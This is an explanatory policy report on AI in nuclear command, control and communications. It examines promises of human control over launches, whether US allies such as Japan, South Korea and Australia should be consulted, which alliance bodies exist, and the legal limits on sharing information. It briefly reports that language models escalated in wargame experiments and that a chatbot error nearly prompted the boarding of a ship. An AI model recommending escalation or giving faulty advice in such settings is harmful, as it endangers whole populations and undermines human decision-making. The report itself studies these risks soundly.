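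A state's refusal to promise human control over nuclear launches can be more informative than an unverified promise, provided that governments that haven't automated their launches seldom refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that another state has secretly automated its launches. It expects 90% of governments without such a system to make the promise, and 60% of governments with one, because they risk little by lying. A promise would then lower Washington's estimate only to about 14%, while a refusal would raise it to 50%. Russia has other reasons to reject a text that Western governments drafted, so its silence is weaker evidence of automation than this example suggests.

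A promise is more convincing when breaking it is harder to hide. If a government writes the rule into law, trains its crews to follow it and tells them to report violations, many people would have to keep quiet to hide a secret automatic mode. If only 10% of governments with such a system would then make the promise, the chance that a government making it has one would fall from 20% to about 3%. China is unlikely to accept that much openness soon, but the United States could take these steps alone. Congress could begin by extending its statement of policy to warning and attack assessment.

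Promises can also be useful at home, even if no foreign government believes them. An officer who is told to buy software that skips the human assessment can point to the 2022 formula and ask for an explanation. The wide wording helps the officer more, because under the narrow wording a general can reply that the president still decides. The officer can rely on the promise only while it remains policy, which is a good reason to put it into law.

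War on the Rocks compares the US–China arrangements with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and improve communication. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misjudging each other. Such measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement, the Vienna Document. But a government that openly dropped its promise of human control would at least alert its rivals to the change and give them time to ask why before the next alarm.

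## Do umbrella states need a say over AI in their guarantor's NC3?

The Biden–Xi statement and the AI dialogue of 2026 involve only the United States and China. Japan, Poland and Australia have no part in them, although a failure of American NC3 could drag all three into a nuclear war or leave them undefended in one. They have an obvious interest in how Washington uses AI in NC3. Whether they should also have a say is harder to settle, partly because "a say" can mean different things:

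| | What Washington would do about a new AI warning system | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Tell Japan once the system is in service | The United States |
| Consulting | Ask for Japan's views while the system can still change, and explain why it rejects any of them | The United States |
| Giving a veto | Keep the system out of service until Japan agrees | Both |

The United States already consults allies on some nuclear matters. The Pentagon asked for their views while drafting the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, according to Hadley's *Pentagon Solicits Allies' Input In Drafting Nuclear Posture Review* (2021). Some allies also have a veto, but only over their own forces and territory. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, explains that both the US president and European leaders must approve the use of American bombs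 under NATO's sharing arrangements. Allies have much less say in other matters. Van Hooft writes that the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026 without notifying allies.

The president's sole authority to launch does not rule out consulting allies about software. Congress pays for NC3 and private companies build much of it, yet neither has a say in the launch decision. Allies could likewise comment on a warning system without gaining any power over how the president responds to a warning.

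Guarantors should consult allies while they are designing an AI system, because a president with nine minutes to respond to a missile attack can't phone dozens of governments. APLN's *Can South Korea Help Manage Nuclear Risk in the Age of AI?* (2026) summarises a warning by the analyst Salma Malik that military AI could leave leaders less time to consult others. If allies can't speak to the president during an attack, they can only influence the design of the system that informs the president. Critics might also object that consultation takes time, but talks at the design stage might delay a project by a few months, which matters little for a warning model that engineers should test for years anyway. An urgent security fix should not have to wait for these talks.

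### An argument that nobody has published in full

*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, comes closest to arguing that umbrella states need a say. One of its eight recommendations is to consult US allies closely about how AI will affect extended deterrence. The recommendation covers conventional as well as nuclear forces, and the report does not propose giving allies a say over particular NC3 functions. Su and colleagues mention allied consultation only in passing, as a reason to extend a declaration on human control beyond the nuclear-armed states.

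Writers in Asia and Australia have mostly asked what their own countries should do. Malik wants South Korea to lead work on regional rules for military AI and nuclear risk. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* urges Australia to promise that AI will not have final authority in its own forces. Turillazzi (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, excludes alliances from its scope. The United States Studies Centre's *Full knowledge and concurrence* argues in detail for closer talks between Washington and Canberra about nuclear escalation, and much of its reasoning applies to AI too.

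No full published case for consulting umbrella states about AI in NC3 seems to exist. The argument below is a reconstruction, and none of these writers has endorsed it as a whole:

1. Allies would suffer if AI in American NC3 helped to cause a mistaken launch or an escalation.
2. Some allies host parts of NC3 or the forces it commands, and may be targets because of it.
3. The guarantee works only if adversaries believe it and allies trust it, and trust is harder to earn.
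4. AI could damage that trust in ways that allies cannot judge from outside.
5. The United States would suffer too if allies lost trust, especially if they built their own nuclear weapons.
6. Consultation could make the system safer or protect that trust, at an acceptable cost.

If all six are true, the United States should consult its allies before it gives AI an important role in NC3.

### What allies risk and what they provide

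Allies have always known that a nuclear war might take place on their land. Van Hooft writes that West Germany could not accept depending completely on American deterrence during the Cold War, because any escalation would have destroyed German territory. He expects similar fears to return if the United States relies more on new sea-launched nuclear missiles. Europeans might worry that it would abandon them or confine a nuclear exchange to Europe.

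Umbrella states have a stronger claim to a say than other states exposed to this danger, because they have given something in return for protection. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) describes the bargain, in which the United States provides extended deterrence and its partners promise not to seek nuclear weapons. A state that has given up its own nuclear option has good reason to ask how the system it relies on works. The danger alone is not enough to justify a say, since Switzerland and Mexico would also suffer in a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and nobody proposes to consult them about NC3.

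Some allies also provide land, aircraft and data. Australia and the United States set up joint facilities at Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, and at Nurrungar in the 1960s. They were originally meant to warn of Soviet missiles and monitor nuclear explosions, according to the United States Studies Centre, and the joint facilities still support communications with American missile submarines. Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *Performing Fealty in a Nuclear Alliance*, count Pine Gap and the submarine radio station at North West Cape among the critical elements of American nuclear command and intelligence. Australia is also enlarging an air base at Tindal, in the north, for up to six American B-52 bombers. Only some B-52s can carry nuclear weapons.

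Denmark's link to NC3 is the American warning radar in Greenland. Several other NATO countries provide the sites and security for American nuclear bombs on their soil, as Creedon (2026) explains in *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*.

An enemy that wanted to blind American sensors or cut off submarines would have a reason to attack these places. Russian and Chinese target lists are secret, so outsiders cannot confirm that these sites are on them. But Van Hooft notes that fear of becoming a Russian target once led people in NATO countries to call for the removal of American bombs. Most of that opposition faded after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

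Australia has a rule of "full knowledge and concurrence" for its joint facilities with the United States. It means that Australia understands in detail what happens there and approves of its purpose. If the United States wanted to install an AI model at Pine Gap that changed what the facility does, the rule should give Australia a chance to refuse.

The rule might not help if the model were outside Australia. Suppose Pine Gap sent the same data as before to the United States, where new software classified each launch. Nothing would have changed on Australian soil. Australia would still provide the data and run the risk of an attack, but it might not know how the Americans were interpreting the data. The United States Studies Centre similarly asks whether the rule would cover joint military operations, and finds that it has never led to sustained discussion of American nuclear planning.

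### Secrecy and legitimacy

Secrecy is the most serious practical objection. An adversary that knew which signals confused an American model could try to imitate them, and sharing that knowledge with more governments would create more chances of a leak. If each of the 32 states under the American umbrella had a 1% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be more than a quarter.

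The risk of consulting allies depends on what Washington tells them. An ally does not need the source code to discuss whether AI should be able to cancel an alarm, or whether officers will still see the original sensor data. It might need test results, which are more sensitive, but the United States could share those with a few close allies under strict rules. Washington already trusts at least one umbrella state, Australia, with very sensitive information at Pine Gap. Allies might also find weaknesses in the AI before an enemy does. For example, Japan and South Korea track North Korean missile tests with their own radars, and their recordings could reveal errors that American data had not.

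Governments sometimes keep things secret out of habit or to avoid embarrassing an ally. At an Australian Senate hearing in February 2023, Senator Jordan Steele-John asked whether the B-52s visiting Australia would be only the conventional kind. Foreign Minister Penny Wong asked for time to consult. A senior official then read a prepared statement that Australia respected the American policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons. This did not answer Steele-John's question, which was about what the aircraft could carry.

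Scappatura and Tanter point out that the United States had already given Russia detailed information about its B-52s under an arms control treaty, and that anyone can look up how to tell the two kinds apart. Russia therefore already had information that the senators could not get from their own government. Details of an AI warning system are more sensitive, but the United States should still have to explain what harm each disclosure would do.

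The hearing also shows that consultation between governments doesn't necessarily inform the public. Scappatura and Tanter argue that Australian leaders perform sovereignty and openness for voters while trying not to displease Washington. Talks about AI could become part of that performance if ministers used them only to say that the Americans had consulted them. At a minimum, a government should be able to tell its parliament which general questions it raised and whether the answers satisfied it.

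Opponents of nuclear weapons have another reason to be wary of consultation, because giving allied officials a role in making a nuclear system work better might seem to legitimise the weapons. Non-nuclear states had the same fear about the 2023 Political Declaration. This makes consultation uncomfortable for Australia, which has long supported disarmament and belongs to a treaty that bans the stationing of nuclear weapons in the South Pacific.

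But umbrella states have already accepted protection by nuclear weapons, and asking how the warning software works adds little to that acceptance. People who live near a nuclear power station can ask about its safety without supporting nuclear power. An ally could also state its support for disarmament on the record, as the states that endorsed the REAIM text did.

### Why reassuring allies is harder

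Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, later wrote that it took only 5% credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians, but 95% to reassure the Europeans. He was making a point about psychology, not reporting a measurement. A simple model shows how both figures could make sense. Let *p* be the chance that the United States would respond to an attack on an ally:

**The adversary holds back if *p* × R > G**

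**The ally is reassured if (1 − *p*) × L < A**

R is the damage an American response would do to the adversary, and G is what the adversary would gain without one. L is what the ally would lose if it were attacked and the United States did nothing. A is the cost to the ally of an alternative, such as building its own nuclear weapons. If R and L are both 100, and G and A are both 5, the adversary holds back when *p* is above 5%, but the ally feels safe only when *p* is above 95%.

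Suppose the ally thought that *p* was 97%, then heard that American commanders were using AI it knew nothing about and lowered its estimate to 90%. An adversary that made the same change would still hold back, but the ally would no longer be reassured. A doubt far too small to weaken deterrence can thus weaken assurance, and Washington might miss this if it considered only how Moscow and Beijing reacted.

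The numbers are illustrative, and the ally's calculation assumes that an attack takes place. A government that thought an attack very unlikely would accept a much lower *p*. But governments often plan for the worst, and the United States has done a great deal to reassure its allies. During the Cold War, it sent hundreds of thousands of troops and thousands of nuclear warheads to Europe to make up for perceived gaps (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024).

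Telling an ally how quickly AI assesses an attack might reveal something about American plans to launch on warning, which Washington deliberately leaves unclear. But Washington could keep the timing of its response vague and still confirm that officers check every AI alert before it reaches the president. It gains little from letting allies wonder whether a machine could start a war, because it has publicly promised that a human will decide.

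### Entrapment and abandonment

Allies fear both entrapment, in which their guarantor drags them into a war they did not choose, and abandonment, in which it fails to defend them. AI can add to both fears.

Suppose American software mistook a Chinese missile test for an attack, and bombers at Tindal, in Australia, started their engines, as American bombers did during the false alarms of June 1980. Officers might discover the error ten minutes later, but if Chinese commanders had noticed the bombers, they might already be treating the base as a threat. That would put Australia in danger because of software its government had never seen.

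Abandonment could be harder to notice. After a Russian nuclear strike on a base in Poland, a decision-support tool might rank the president's options by how many Americans each would probably kill, which would put waiting first. The president could reject the ranking, but Poland would not know that it existed or that Polish deaths had counted for less. Restraint might well be the right choice, and a human adviser could recommend it for the same reason. Poland's complaint would be that Washington had built the preference into the software without telling its ally.

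Technical failure could also leave an ally undefended. American warning systems look for attacks on allies as well as on the United States. If developers trained a model mostly on long-range missiles, it might be worse at recognising a short-range missile aimed at Seoul. South Korea would want separate test results for such missiles, because a good average score could hide this weakness.

No public evidence shows that any NC3 tool has these faults. The experiments with language models support the fear of entrapment more, since the models often escalated. But an advisory tool with different instructions might recommend restraint, so allies can't tell from those experiments which danger is greater.

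Reducing one fear may increase the other, because a lower alarm threshold means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. The United States Studies Centre finds that Australia has worried mainly about entrapment, partly because it was far from the Soviet threat. A state on Russia's border might prefer a more sensitive system. Consultation would let the engineers know which risks they were imposing on which allies, though the allies would not all agree.

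Allies can also entrap their guarantor. The United States Studies Centre asks whether Australia's future attack submarines will hunt Chinese missile submarines, which could start an escalation that Washington did not want. Australia's uncrewed Bluebottle boats already use neural networks to process sensor signals. Turillazzi describes a 2023 exercise in which they worked with uncrewed American vessels to track an underwater vehicle and direct a helicopter to it. If the software mistook a Chinese missile submarine for something else, the mistake could affect American commanders too. The United States therefore has its own reason to ask how allies use AI, and it is unlikely to get full answers if it won't answer their questions about its own use.

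Consultation might frighten allies who had never thought about AI in NC3, which is a real drawback because Healey's remark suggests that even small doubts matter. But allies will hear about the subject anyway. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) finds that both the United States and China remain opaque about AI's role in NC3, which leaves other governments to rely on rumours and press reports. In September 2026 the press reported that a chatbot's error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. It would be better for an ally to learn about a problem in a briefing, where it can ask questions, than from a leak during a crisis. If an honest briefing showed that a system was unsafe, the ally would be right to worry.

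A briefing could also cover AI's possible benefits. In 2024 General Cotton said that AI could speed up data-sharing with allies and so strengthen deterrence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. If AI helped South Korean and American officers compare radar tracks sooner, they might catch a false alarm earlier. South Korea would have to know enough about the software to decide how far to trust it.

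### A guarantee already in doubt

All this comes at a bad time for the guarantee. According to the Center for Global Security Research's *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), President Trump's sometimes contradictory statements have raised urgent questions about the umbrella and led allies to look for alternatives. Van Hooft lists the administration's actions since Trump returned to office. In 2025 it ended its aid to Ukraine and imposed tariffs on allies. In early 2026 it announced that it would acquire Greenland, which belongs to a NATO member, by any means necessary. After starting the war against Iran, it criticised allies for not sending their navies to the Persian Gulf and threatened to leave NATO.

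Specialists disagree about how to read the administration's 2026 National Defense Strategy. Van Hooft takes it to mean that the United States will continue to provide extended nuclear deterrence for NATO. Creedon, who led a congressional commission on nuclear posture in 2023, finds almost nothing about extended deterrence in it beyond a brief reference to NATO. Allied governments will probably also find it hard to agree on how firm the promise is.

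The American weapons programmes are more reassuring. Creedon notes that the United States spent ten years and about $10 billion on the new version of the bomb it now keeps in Europe. It is also speeding up work on a nuclear cruise missile for submarines, mainly for the Indo-Pacific, and plans a limited deployment by 2032. Submarines carry the only American nuclear weapons now deployed in that region, so Asian allies depend heavily on communications with those submarines.

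If allies lost faith in the guarantee, some might build nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Will Everyone Get Nukes*, Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, calls extended deterrence America's best tool against proliferation. According to Creedon, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, partly because of the guarantee, but also because the United States put pressure on allies and most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

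Van Hooft reports that the public and some of the elite in South Korea and Japan favour acquiring nuclear weapons. He thinks more states will make technical preparations so that they could build a bomb later, but he does not expect several to rush for one, because that would be hard to do in secret. Others are buying precise conventional missiles or turning to France, whose 2026 offer of closer nuclear cooperation could raise the same questions about AI in French NC3.

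AI has played little visible part in these doubts. Van Hooft argues that allies care more about America's political commitment than about the number or quality of its weapons. Consultations about warning software cannot make up for a threat to annex Greenland. There is no evidence that any ally has considered building nuclear weapons because of AI in NC3, so the claim that consultation would prevent proliferation is the weakest part of the case. More plausibly, allies who already distrust Washington will assume the worst about a technical change that nobody explains to them.

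Cold War history offers some support for consultation. Van Hooft credits the guarantees, including nuclear sharing, with dissuading European allies from starting their own nuclear programmes, and says that NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gave those allies insight into American planning. But the United States also had large forces in Europe, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from consultation.

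The argument from proliferation also holds only if Washington wants to prevent proliferation. President Eisenhower thought letting some allies have nuclear weapons would be fair and would allow the United States to bring troops home. Creedon asks whether the present government might again want allies to develop their own weapons. If it did, it would have less reason to reassure them, but it would still need their bases and radars and could still benefit from their data.

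### Why allies should not have a general veto

Informing allies after a system enters service is better than telling them nothing, but it is too late for them to help improve the design. If Japan heard about a new warning model only then, it couldn't contribute its own radar recordings to the tests or ask for a different alarm threshold before American officers had trained with the existing one.

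Giving all 32 NATO governments a veto would cause worse problems. Any of them could block a change that made false alarms rarer for all of them, or withhold its consent to get something unrelated. This is plausible, since Türkiye and Hungary delayed Sweden's entry into NATO until 2024. The United States would also be unlikely to accept a veto, because its NC3 protects its own population too. Consultation lets allies point out a danger while leaving the decision with the government that operates the system.

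Host states can reasonably ask for more where AI would run on their territory or direct their forces. Australia already has a right, in principle, to be informed and to agree to what happens at Pine Gap under the policy of "full knowledge and concurrence", and Denmark could seek a similar rule for the radar in Greenland. Host states should at least know what software in the United States does with their data and how it performs in tests. Even without a formal veto, they have some bargaining power because the United States would find it difficult to replace a radar in Greenland or a submarine radio station in Western Australia.

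## Which allied consultation bodies exist, and have they discussed AI?

The United States could use existing bodies to consult its allies about AI in NC3. It already discusses nuclear policy with nearly all of NATO in one group, and with South Korea, Japan and Australia separately. France began similar talks with its neighbours in 2026. The main public statements from these talks in 2026 do not mention AI in NC3, though much of the discussion is secret.

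| Channel | Members and level | Mandate | What allies learn | What allies can influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) | Every NATO member except France; usually defence ministers | All NATO nuclear matters, including command and control systems | Policy, plans, forces and exercises | Joint policy, which needs everyone's agreement |
| NATO's High Level Group | Policy directors from allied capitals, with an American chair | Advice to the NPG, including on weapons safety | More detail on the same subjects | The advice that ministers receive |
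| US–South Korea Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG) | Senior defence, foreign affairs and intelligence officials | Crisis consultation, information sharing, and South Korean support for nuclear operations | Secret information, under rules signed in June 2026 | Procedures, exercises and the role of South Korean forces |
| US–Japan Extended Deterrence Dialogue | Foreign and defence officials and military officers | Regional threats, nuclear and missile defence policy, arms control | Briefings on American forces and their modernisation | Crisis communication, public messaging and the role of Japanese forces |
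| Australia's arrangements | Regular meetings of ministers and officials; no group like the NPG | The alliance in general, plus a rule for joint facilities | Details of what the facilities do | Activities at the facilities |
| France's "forward deterrence" | Ten European partners in separate talks; president and chancellor in Germany's case | Doctrine, exercises, conventional support and early warning | Some French practices | Their own contribution and shared warning systems |

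### Why some allies have more influence

Allies tend to have more influence where they contribute something the guarantor needs. Several NATO members fly the aircraft that would carry American nuclear bombs, so the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group has practical matters to settle. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, the group also deals with the "consultation, command and control systems" for NATO's nuclear weapons, so AI in those systems falls within its mandate. It is less clear whether the mandate covers the satellites, radars and planning software that serve the American president, because these are national systems.

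The NPG decides by consensus, so any of its 31 members can block a new NATO policy. But the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of its bombs in Europe, as NATO puts it, and can change its own software without asking the group. The High Level Group, which does more detailed work, took over responsibility for weapons safety in 1998–99 and can pass specific questions to a working group. NATO (2026) reports that members also practised consulting each other at the group's February 2026 meeting. Two days later, Britain hosted NATO ambassadors and commanders for similar practice, according to the UK government's *UK Hosts Senior NATO Leaders to discuss Nuclear Deterrence* (2026).

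Presidents Biden and Yoon agreed to create the Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG) in April 2023, and officials first met that July, according to the White House's *Joint Readout of the Inaugural U.S.-ROK Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2023). Because South Korea hosts no American nuclear weapons, much of the group's work concerns "conventional-nuclear integration", in which South Korean forces would support an American nuclear operation with intelligence, air defence or precise conventional strikes. The two countries first rehearsed a crisis in a tabletop simulation in September 2024, according to US Indo-Pacific Command's *Joint Statement on the U.S.-ROK Nuclear Consultative Group Simulation* (2024).

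Sohn (2026), in *Redesigning Extended Deterrence in the Third Nuclear Age*, argues that this still leaves South Korea out of the most important decisions. The United States alone decides what to strike, in what order and when to escalate. Sohn, a professor at South Korea's defence university, wants his country to help design the strategy instead of commenting on it afterwards. He is advocating a larger role for South Korea, but nothing in the public statements suggests he understates its current one. If the United States treated AI planning tools like the plans, South Korea would see them only after Americans had designed them.

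The next NCG meeting is due in Washington on 7 and 8 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on NK nuclear deterrence* (2026). Robert Soofer, the Pentagon official who will lead the American side, also chairs NATO's High Level Group, which should make it easier for Washington to give European and Korean allies consistent answers if they ask about AI.

Japan's dialogue dates from 2010. In *Extended Deterrence Policy Committee*, Lewis (2010) asked what American officials could usefully discuss with Tokyo and Seoul, whose forces would not deliver nuclear weapons. He worried that the talks would become another seminar on deterrence, so he proposed including missile defence and conventional forces, where Japan had real decisions to make. Early-warning software fits this approach well because Japan has its own radar data to contribute.

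The dialogue has since become more practical. The June 2026 meeting included a tabletop exercise, and officers from US Strategic Command attended, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on the June 2026 Japan-U.S. Extended Deterrence Dialogue* (2026). Japanese officials can therefore question people who work with American NC3. Ministers also met on extended deterrence in July 2024, as the US Department of Defense's *Joint Statement of the U.S.-Japan Ministerial Meeting on Extended Deterrence* (2024) shows.

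The US and Japanese governments adopted guidelines for extended deterrence in December 2024. The public summary, US Indo-Pacific Command's *Guidelines for Extended Deterrence* (2024), says only that they strengthen existing procedures for consultation and communication and address public messaging. The Japanese government kept the details secret, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. Draw Up Guidelines for Extended Deterrence*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the guidelines require the United States to call Japan during a crisis or brief it on software.

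Australia has no equivalent of the US-South Korea Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG). Its foreign and defence ministers regularly meet their American counterparts, and officials discuss extended deterrence in a Strategic Policy Dialogue but publish very little about it. Australia's strongest right is still the "full knowledge and concurrence" rule, which covers only joint facilities such as Pine Gap.

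### What France offers

France lets its new partners see more of its nuclear forces than before but gives them no part in its decisions. In the speech that launched forward deterrence, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République* (2026), Macron ruled out sharing the final decision, its planning or its execution. He also ruled out a guarantee in the strict sense, arguing that a rigid promise would lower the nuclear threshold. Partners can join exercises, support French nuclear operations with conventional forces and temporarily host French aircraft. In October, for example, British fighters escorted French ones during a simulated nuclear strike, according to *Britain escorts French nuclear strike. Nine more European allies could follow* (Defence24, 2026).

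Eight countries joined the French arrangement at first, and Norway and Finland followed later in the year. One of the ten, Britain, has its own nuclear weapons. France talks to each partner separately, so defence officials phone each other to compare what Paris has told them, according to *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. If France described an AI system differently to Poland and Germany, they might find out only through such a call. In NATO's Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), all the ministers can hear the same briefing.

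Germany has the most senior channel with France, a steering group under the French president and the German chancellor. Its confidential talks cover how conventional forces, long-range missiles and missile defence fit with nuclear deterrence, according to a July declaration by the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026). Macron promised to explain "some aspects of how we operate" but argued against complete transparency (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Germany and France initiate nuclear cooperation as Europe seeks greater security independence*, 2026). France also keeps its own communication links to its nuclear forces, according to the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française*.

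Germany may have more influence over early warning. France and Germany are developing JEWEL, a network of satellites and radars for detecting missiles. In the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, the minister describes a planned centre that would analyse the data and alert all the partner governments. As a co-developer, Germany could help decide how any AI in that centre classifies a launch before anyone installs it. The French government presents JEWEL as a way to manage conflicts below the nuclear threshold, and no public document connects it to a French decision to launch nuclear weapons. But a French president would be very unlikely to ignore its data if Russian missiles were approaching.

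### How the NPG began

NATO's Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) grew out of a dispute about information. In the 1950s, American officials told their allies little about the nuclear weapons in NATO's war plans. Allies did not know how many weapons the United States had or how it meant to use them. *A nuclear education*, a history of the group's origins, describes how American officials gradually realised that this secrecy was causing some of the alliance's worst tensions.

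At a meeting in Athens in 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave allied ministers a much fuller account of American strategy. The United States and Britain also promised to consult them before using nuclear weapons, if time and circumstances allowed. Some allies were still dissatisfied, and West Germany in particular wanted a share in the weapons. The United States had proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile ships that several allies would own together and sail with mixed crews, but it never won enough support. Alberque (2017) presents it as an attempt to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

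McNamara offered consultation instead, and in 1965 he brought defence ministers together in a Special Committee with working groups on nuclear planning, data exchange and communications. So allies were asking about parts of NC3 before the NPG existed. They learned little at first. According to an American record published by the US State Department, the early briefings were too descriptive and implied that planning, communications, and command and control were already in good order. Several ministers concluded that governments would have to do most of the analysis themselves. A briefing on AI could disappoint allies in the same way if it explained what the software does but not how it fails.

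The committee nevertheless seems to have helped. Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, found that West Germany had pressed less urgently for shared ownership since spring 1965. He attributed this partly to the committee, which had given Germany a place to raise its concerns, but also to the halt in talks on the joint fleet and to the crisis France was causing in NATO, which took up everyone's attention. His analysis supports only the claim that consultation helped ease the pressure.

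NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) in December 1966, and the group first met in Washington the following April. Until 1979, only seven countries attended at a time, four with permanent seats and the others in rotation. Members soon gained some influence over nuclear policy, although the United States kept control of its weapons. In 1969 the group adopted guidelines on how NATO might first use tactical nuclear weapons, based largely on a paper by the British and German defence ministers.

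This is a good precedent for discussing the rules under which AI operates, but a weaker one for expecting Washington to act soon. In the 1960s, West Germany was openly asking for a share in nuclear weapons, which gave the United States a strong reason to offer it an alternative. No ally is putting similar pressure on Washington over AI.

### Locks on weapons in Europe

In the same years, worries about weapons on allied bases led to changes in the weapons. In late 1960 members of Congress toured bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a nuclear weapons physicist. At one German base they found American bombs loaded on German aircraft, guarded by a single young American soldier. The soldier could have done little if the pilots had decided to take off or someone had seized the base during a coup.

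Engineers at an American weapons laboratory developed the permissive action link, the coded lock that most US weapons now have. It interrupts a circuit the weapon needs to arm. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Some officers objected that a code might not arrive in time during a war, but in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe.

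The locks show that alliance problems can lead to a lasting technical control. A government can also explain such a safeguard without giving away its secrets. A Pentagon official described the locks publicly in 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, but the codes stayed secret. Washington could do the same with a rule that its software can't cancel an alarm by itself.

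The comparison has limits, since allies did not ask for the locks or design them. Americans installed them partly because they did not fully trust their allies' soldiers, whereas consultation about AI would deal with allies' doubts about the United States.

The technology is different too. A lock has one function, and an engineer can show an ally that the weapon will not arm without the code. Tests can't give the same assurance about a warning model, and an update can change its behaviour. The lock was also on the bomb at an allied base, while most of the AI would run on computers in the United States. An ally might therefore need test results for each major version of the software, not just a single demonstration.

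### What the public record contains

NATO's Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) met on 18 June 2026 and issued a five-sentence statement, which NATO (2026) published in full. Ministers agreed to modernise NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its nuclear planning. The statement does not mention AI, machine learning or automation.

Asked what stronger planning meant, a senior NATO official told journalists that the right planning and communications would let allies decide "at the speed of relevance", according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*. AI is one way to speed up planning, but so are better radios and simpler procedures, so the remark is not evidence that ministers discussed AI.

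The other public documents are much the same:

| Public document | Closest subject to AI in NC3 | Mention of AI |
|---|---|---|
| High Level Group, February 2026 | Effectiveness, safety and security of NATO's deterrent | None |
| Macron's speech, March 2026 | Early warning and special communication links | None |
| US–Japan dialogue, June 2026 | Modernisation of American nuclear forces | None |
| US–South Korea NCG, June 2026 | Crisis consultation and risk reduction | None |
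| Franco-German declaration, July 2026 | Shared early warning | One, in a plan for a European digital network |

The French and German governments will examine whether to build a secure data network that takes account of both countries' AI and cloud software. The declaration lists this under defence cooperation, separately from the nuclear talks, and does not link it to nuclear command.

Officials may still have discussed the subject in private. The June statement was the NPG's first since 2007, but the group kept meeting in between, so its public statements don't reflect everything ministers discuss. The ministers also agreed an underlying report in June, which could cover far more than the statement's five sentences. AI might also come up in other parts of NATO, which has had a general AI strategy since 2021.

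The absence of AI from these bodies' public statements is only weak evidence that they haven't discussed it. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 50% chance that the NPG had discussed AI in NC3, and a 10% chance that it would mention such a discussion in a short statement. A statement that omits AI should then lower our estimate only to about 47%. The NCG publishes a list of its work, so an omission there is slightly stronger evidence. If the NCG would mention such a discussion 40% of the time, the same 50% estimate would fall to about 38%. Even then, "risk reduction" could easily include AI without anyone naming it.

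Older NPG statements are more informative. *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués*, on the walberque blog, lists those from 1967 to 2007 with many of their topics, and notes that Denmark and Greece sometimes recorded reservations. Documents on nuclear planning, including records of private discussions, become eligible for release only after 50 years, according to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group*, an archive collection, so a paper on AI from June 2026 might stay secret until at least 2076. Allied parliaments could find out sooner whether anyone has raised the subject by asking their defence ministers, who could answer without revealing what was said.

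### What American law lets allies see

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing nuclear weapons secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Congress relaxed the law in the 1950s, but it still puts information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons in a special category, "Restricted Data". An official can't share such data with an ally just because the ally has promised to keep it secret.

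The president can authorise sharing it with an ally or an alliance for four purposes:

- developing defence plans;
- training people to use nuclear weapons or defend against them;
- assessing an enemy's nuclear capabilities;
- developing compatible delivery systems, such as aircraft that can carry American bombs.

The president must also find that sharing will help the common defence without creating an unreasonable risk, and the ally must contribute substantially to that defence. Sharing can begin only after a formal agreement that Congress has had time to review. NATO members have had such an agreement since the 1960s, and NATO marks information shared under it "ATOMAL". Britain has a much broader arrangement that includes weapon design.

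Much of what allies would want to know about AI in early warning probably falls outside this category. Software that distinguishes a rocket plume from a sunlit cloud doesn't reveal how a bomb works. It would still be secret, but the United States could share it under its ordinary rules for military information if the agencies that own the data agreed and the ally could protect it. A tool that ranks nuclear strike options is different because it would contain information about how the United States would use its weapons. Officials also put the most sensitive details of nuclear command in a separate category that few Americans with top-secret clearance can see, so an ally is very unlikely to see them.

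South Korea's position has recently improved. At the June 2026 meeting, the United States and South Korea signed guidelines for protecting the information that the NCG needs, according to the US Department of War's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026). The guidelines, whose text is not public, should make it easier to share secret information, but they can't override the Atomic Energy Act.

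The Non-Proliferation Treaty is less of an obstacle. It forbids nuclear-armed members to hand over nuclear weapons or control of them, or to help other states build their own. Telling Japan how often a warning model raises a false alarm would not break either rule.

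## How could allies and guarantor decide which NC3 functions may use AI?

A guarantor and its allies could decide whether each function may use AI by asking how much harm a software error could do and whether anyone would catch it in time. No government seems to have published a procedure for doing this. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says there are still no agreed definitions, rules or accountability mechanisms for human control. But think tanks have worked out many parts of such a procedure, and the one below combines them.

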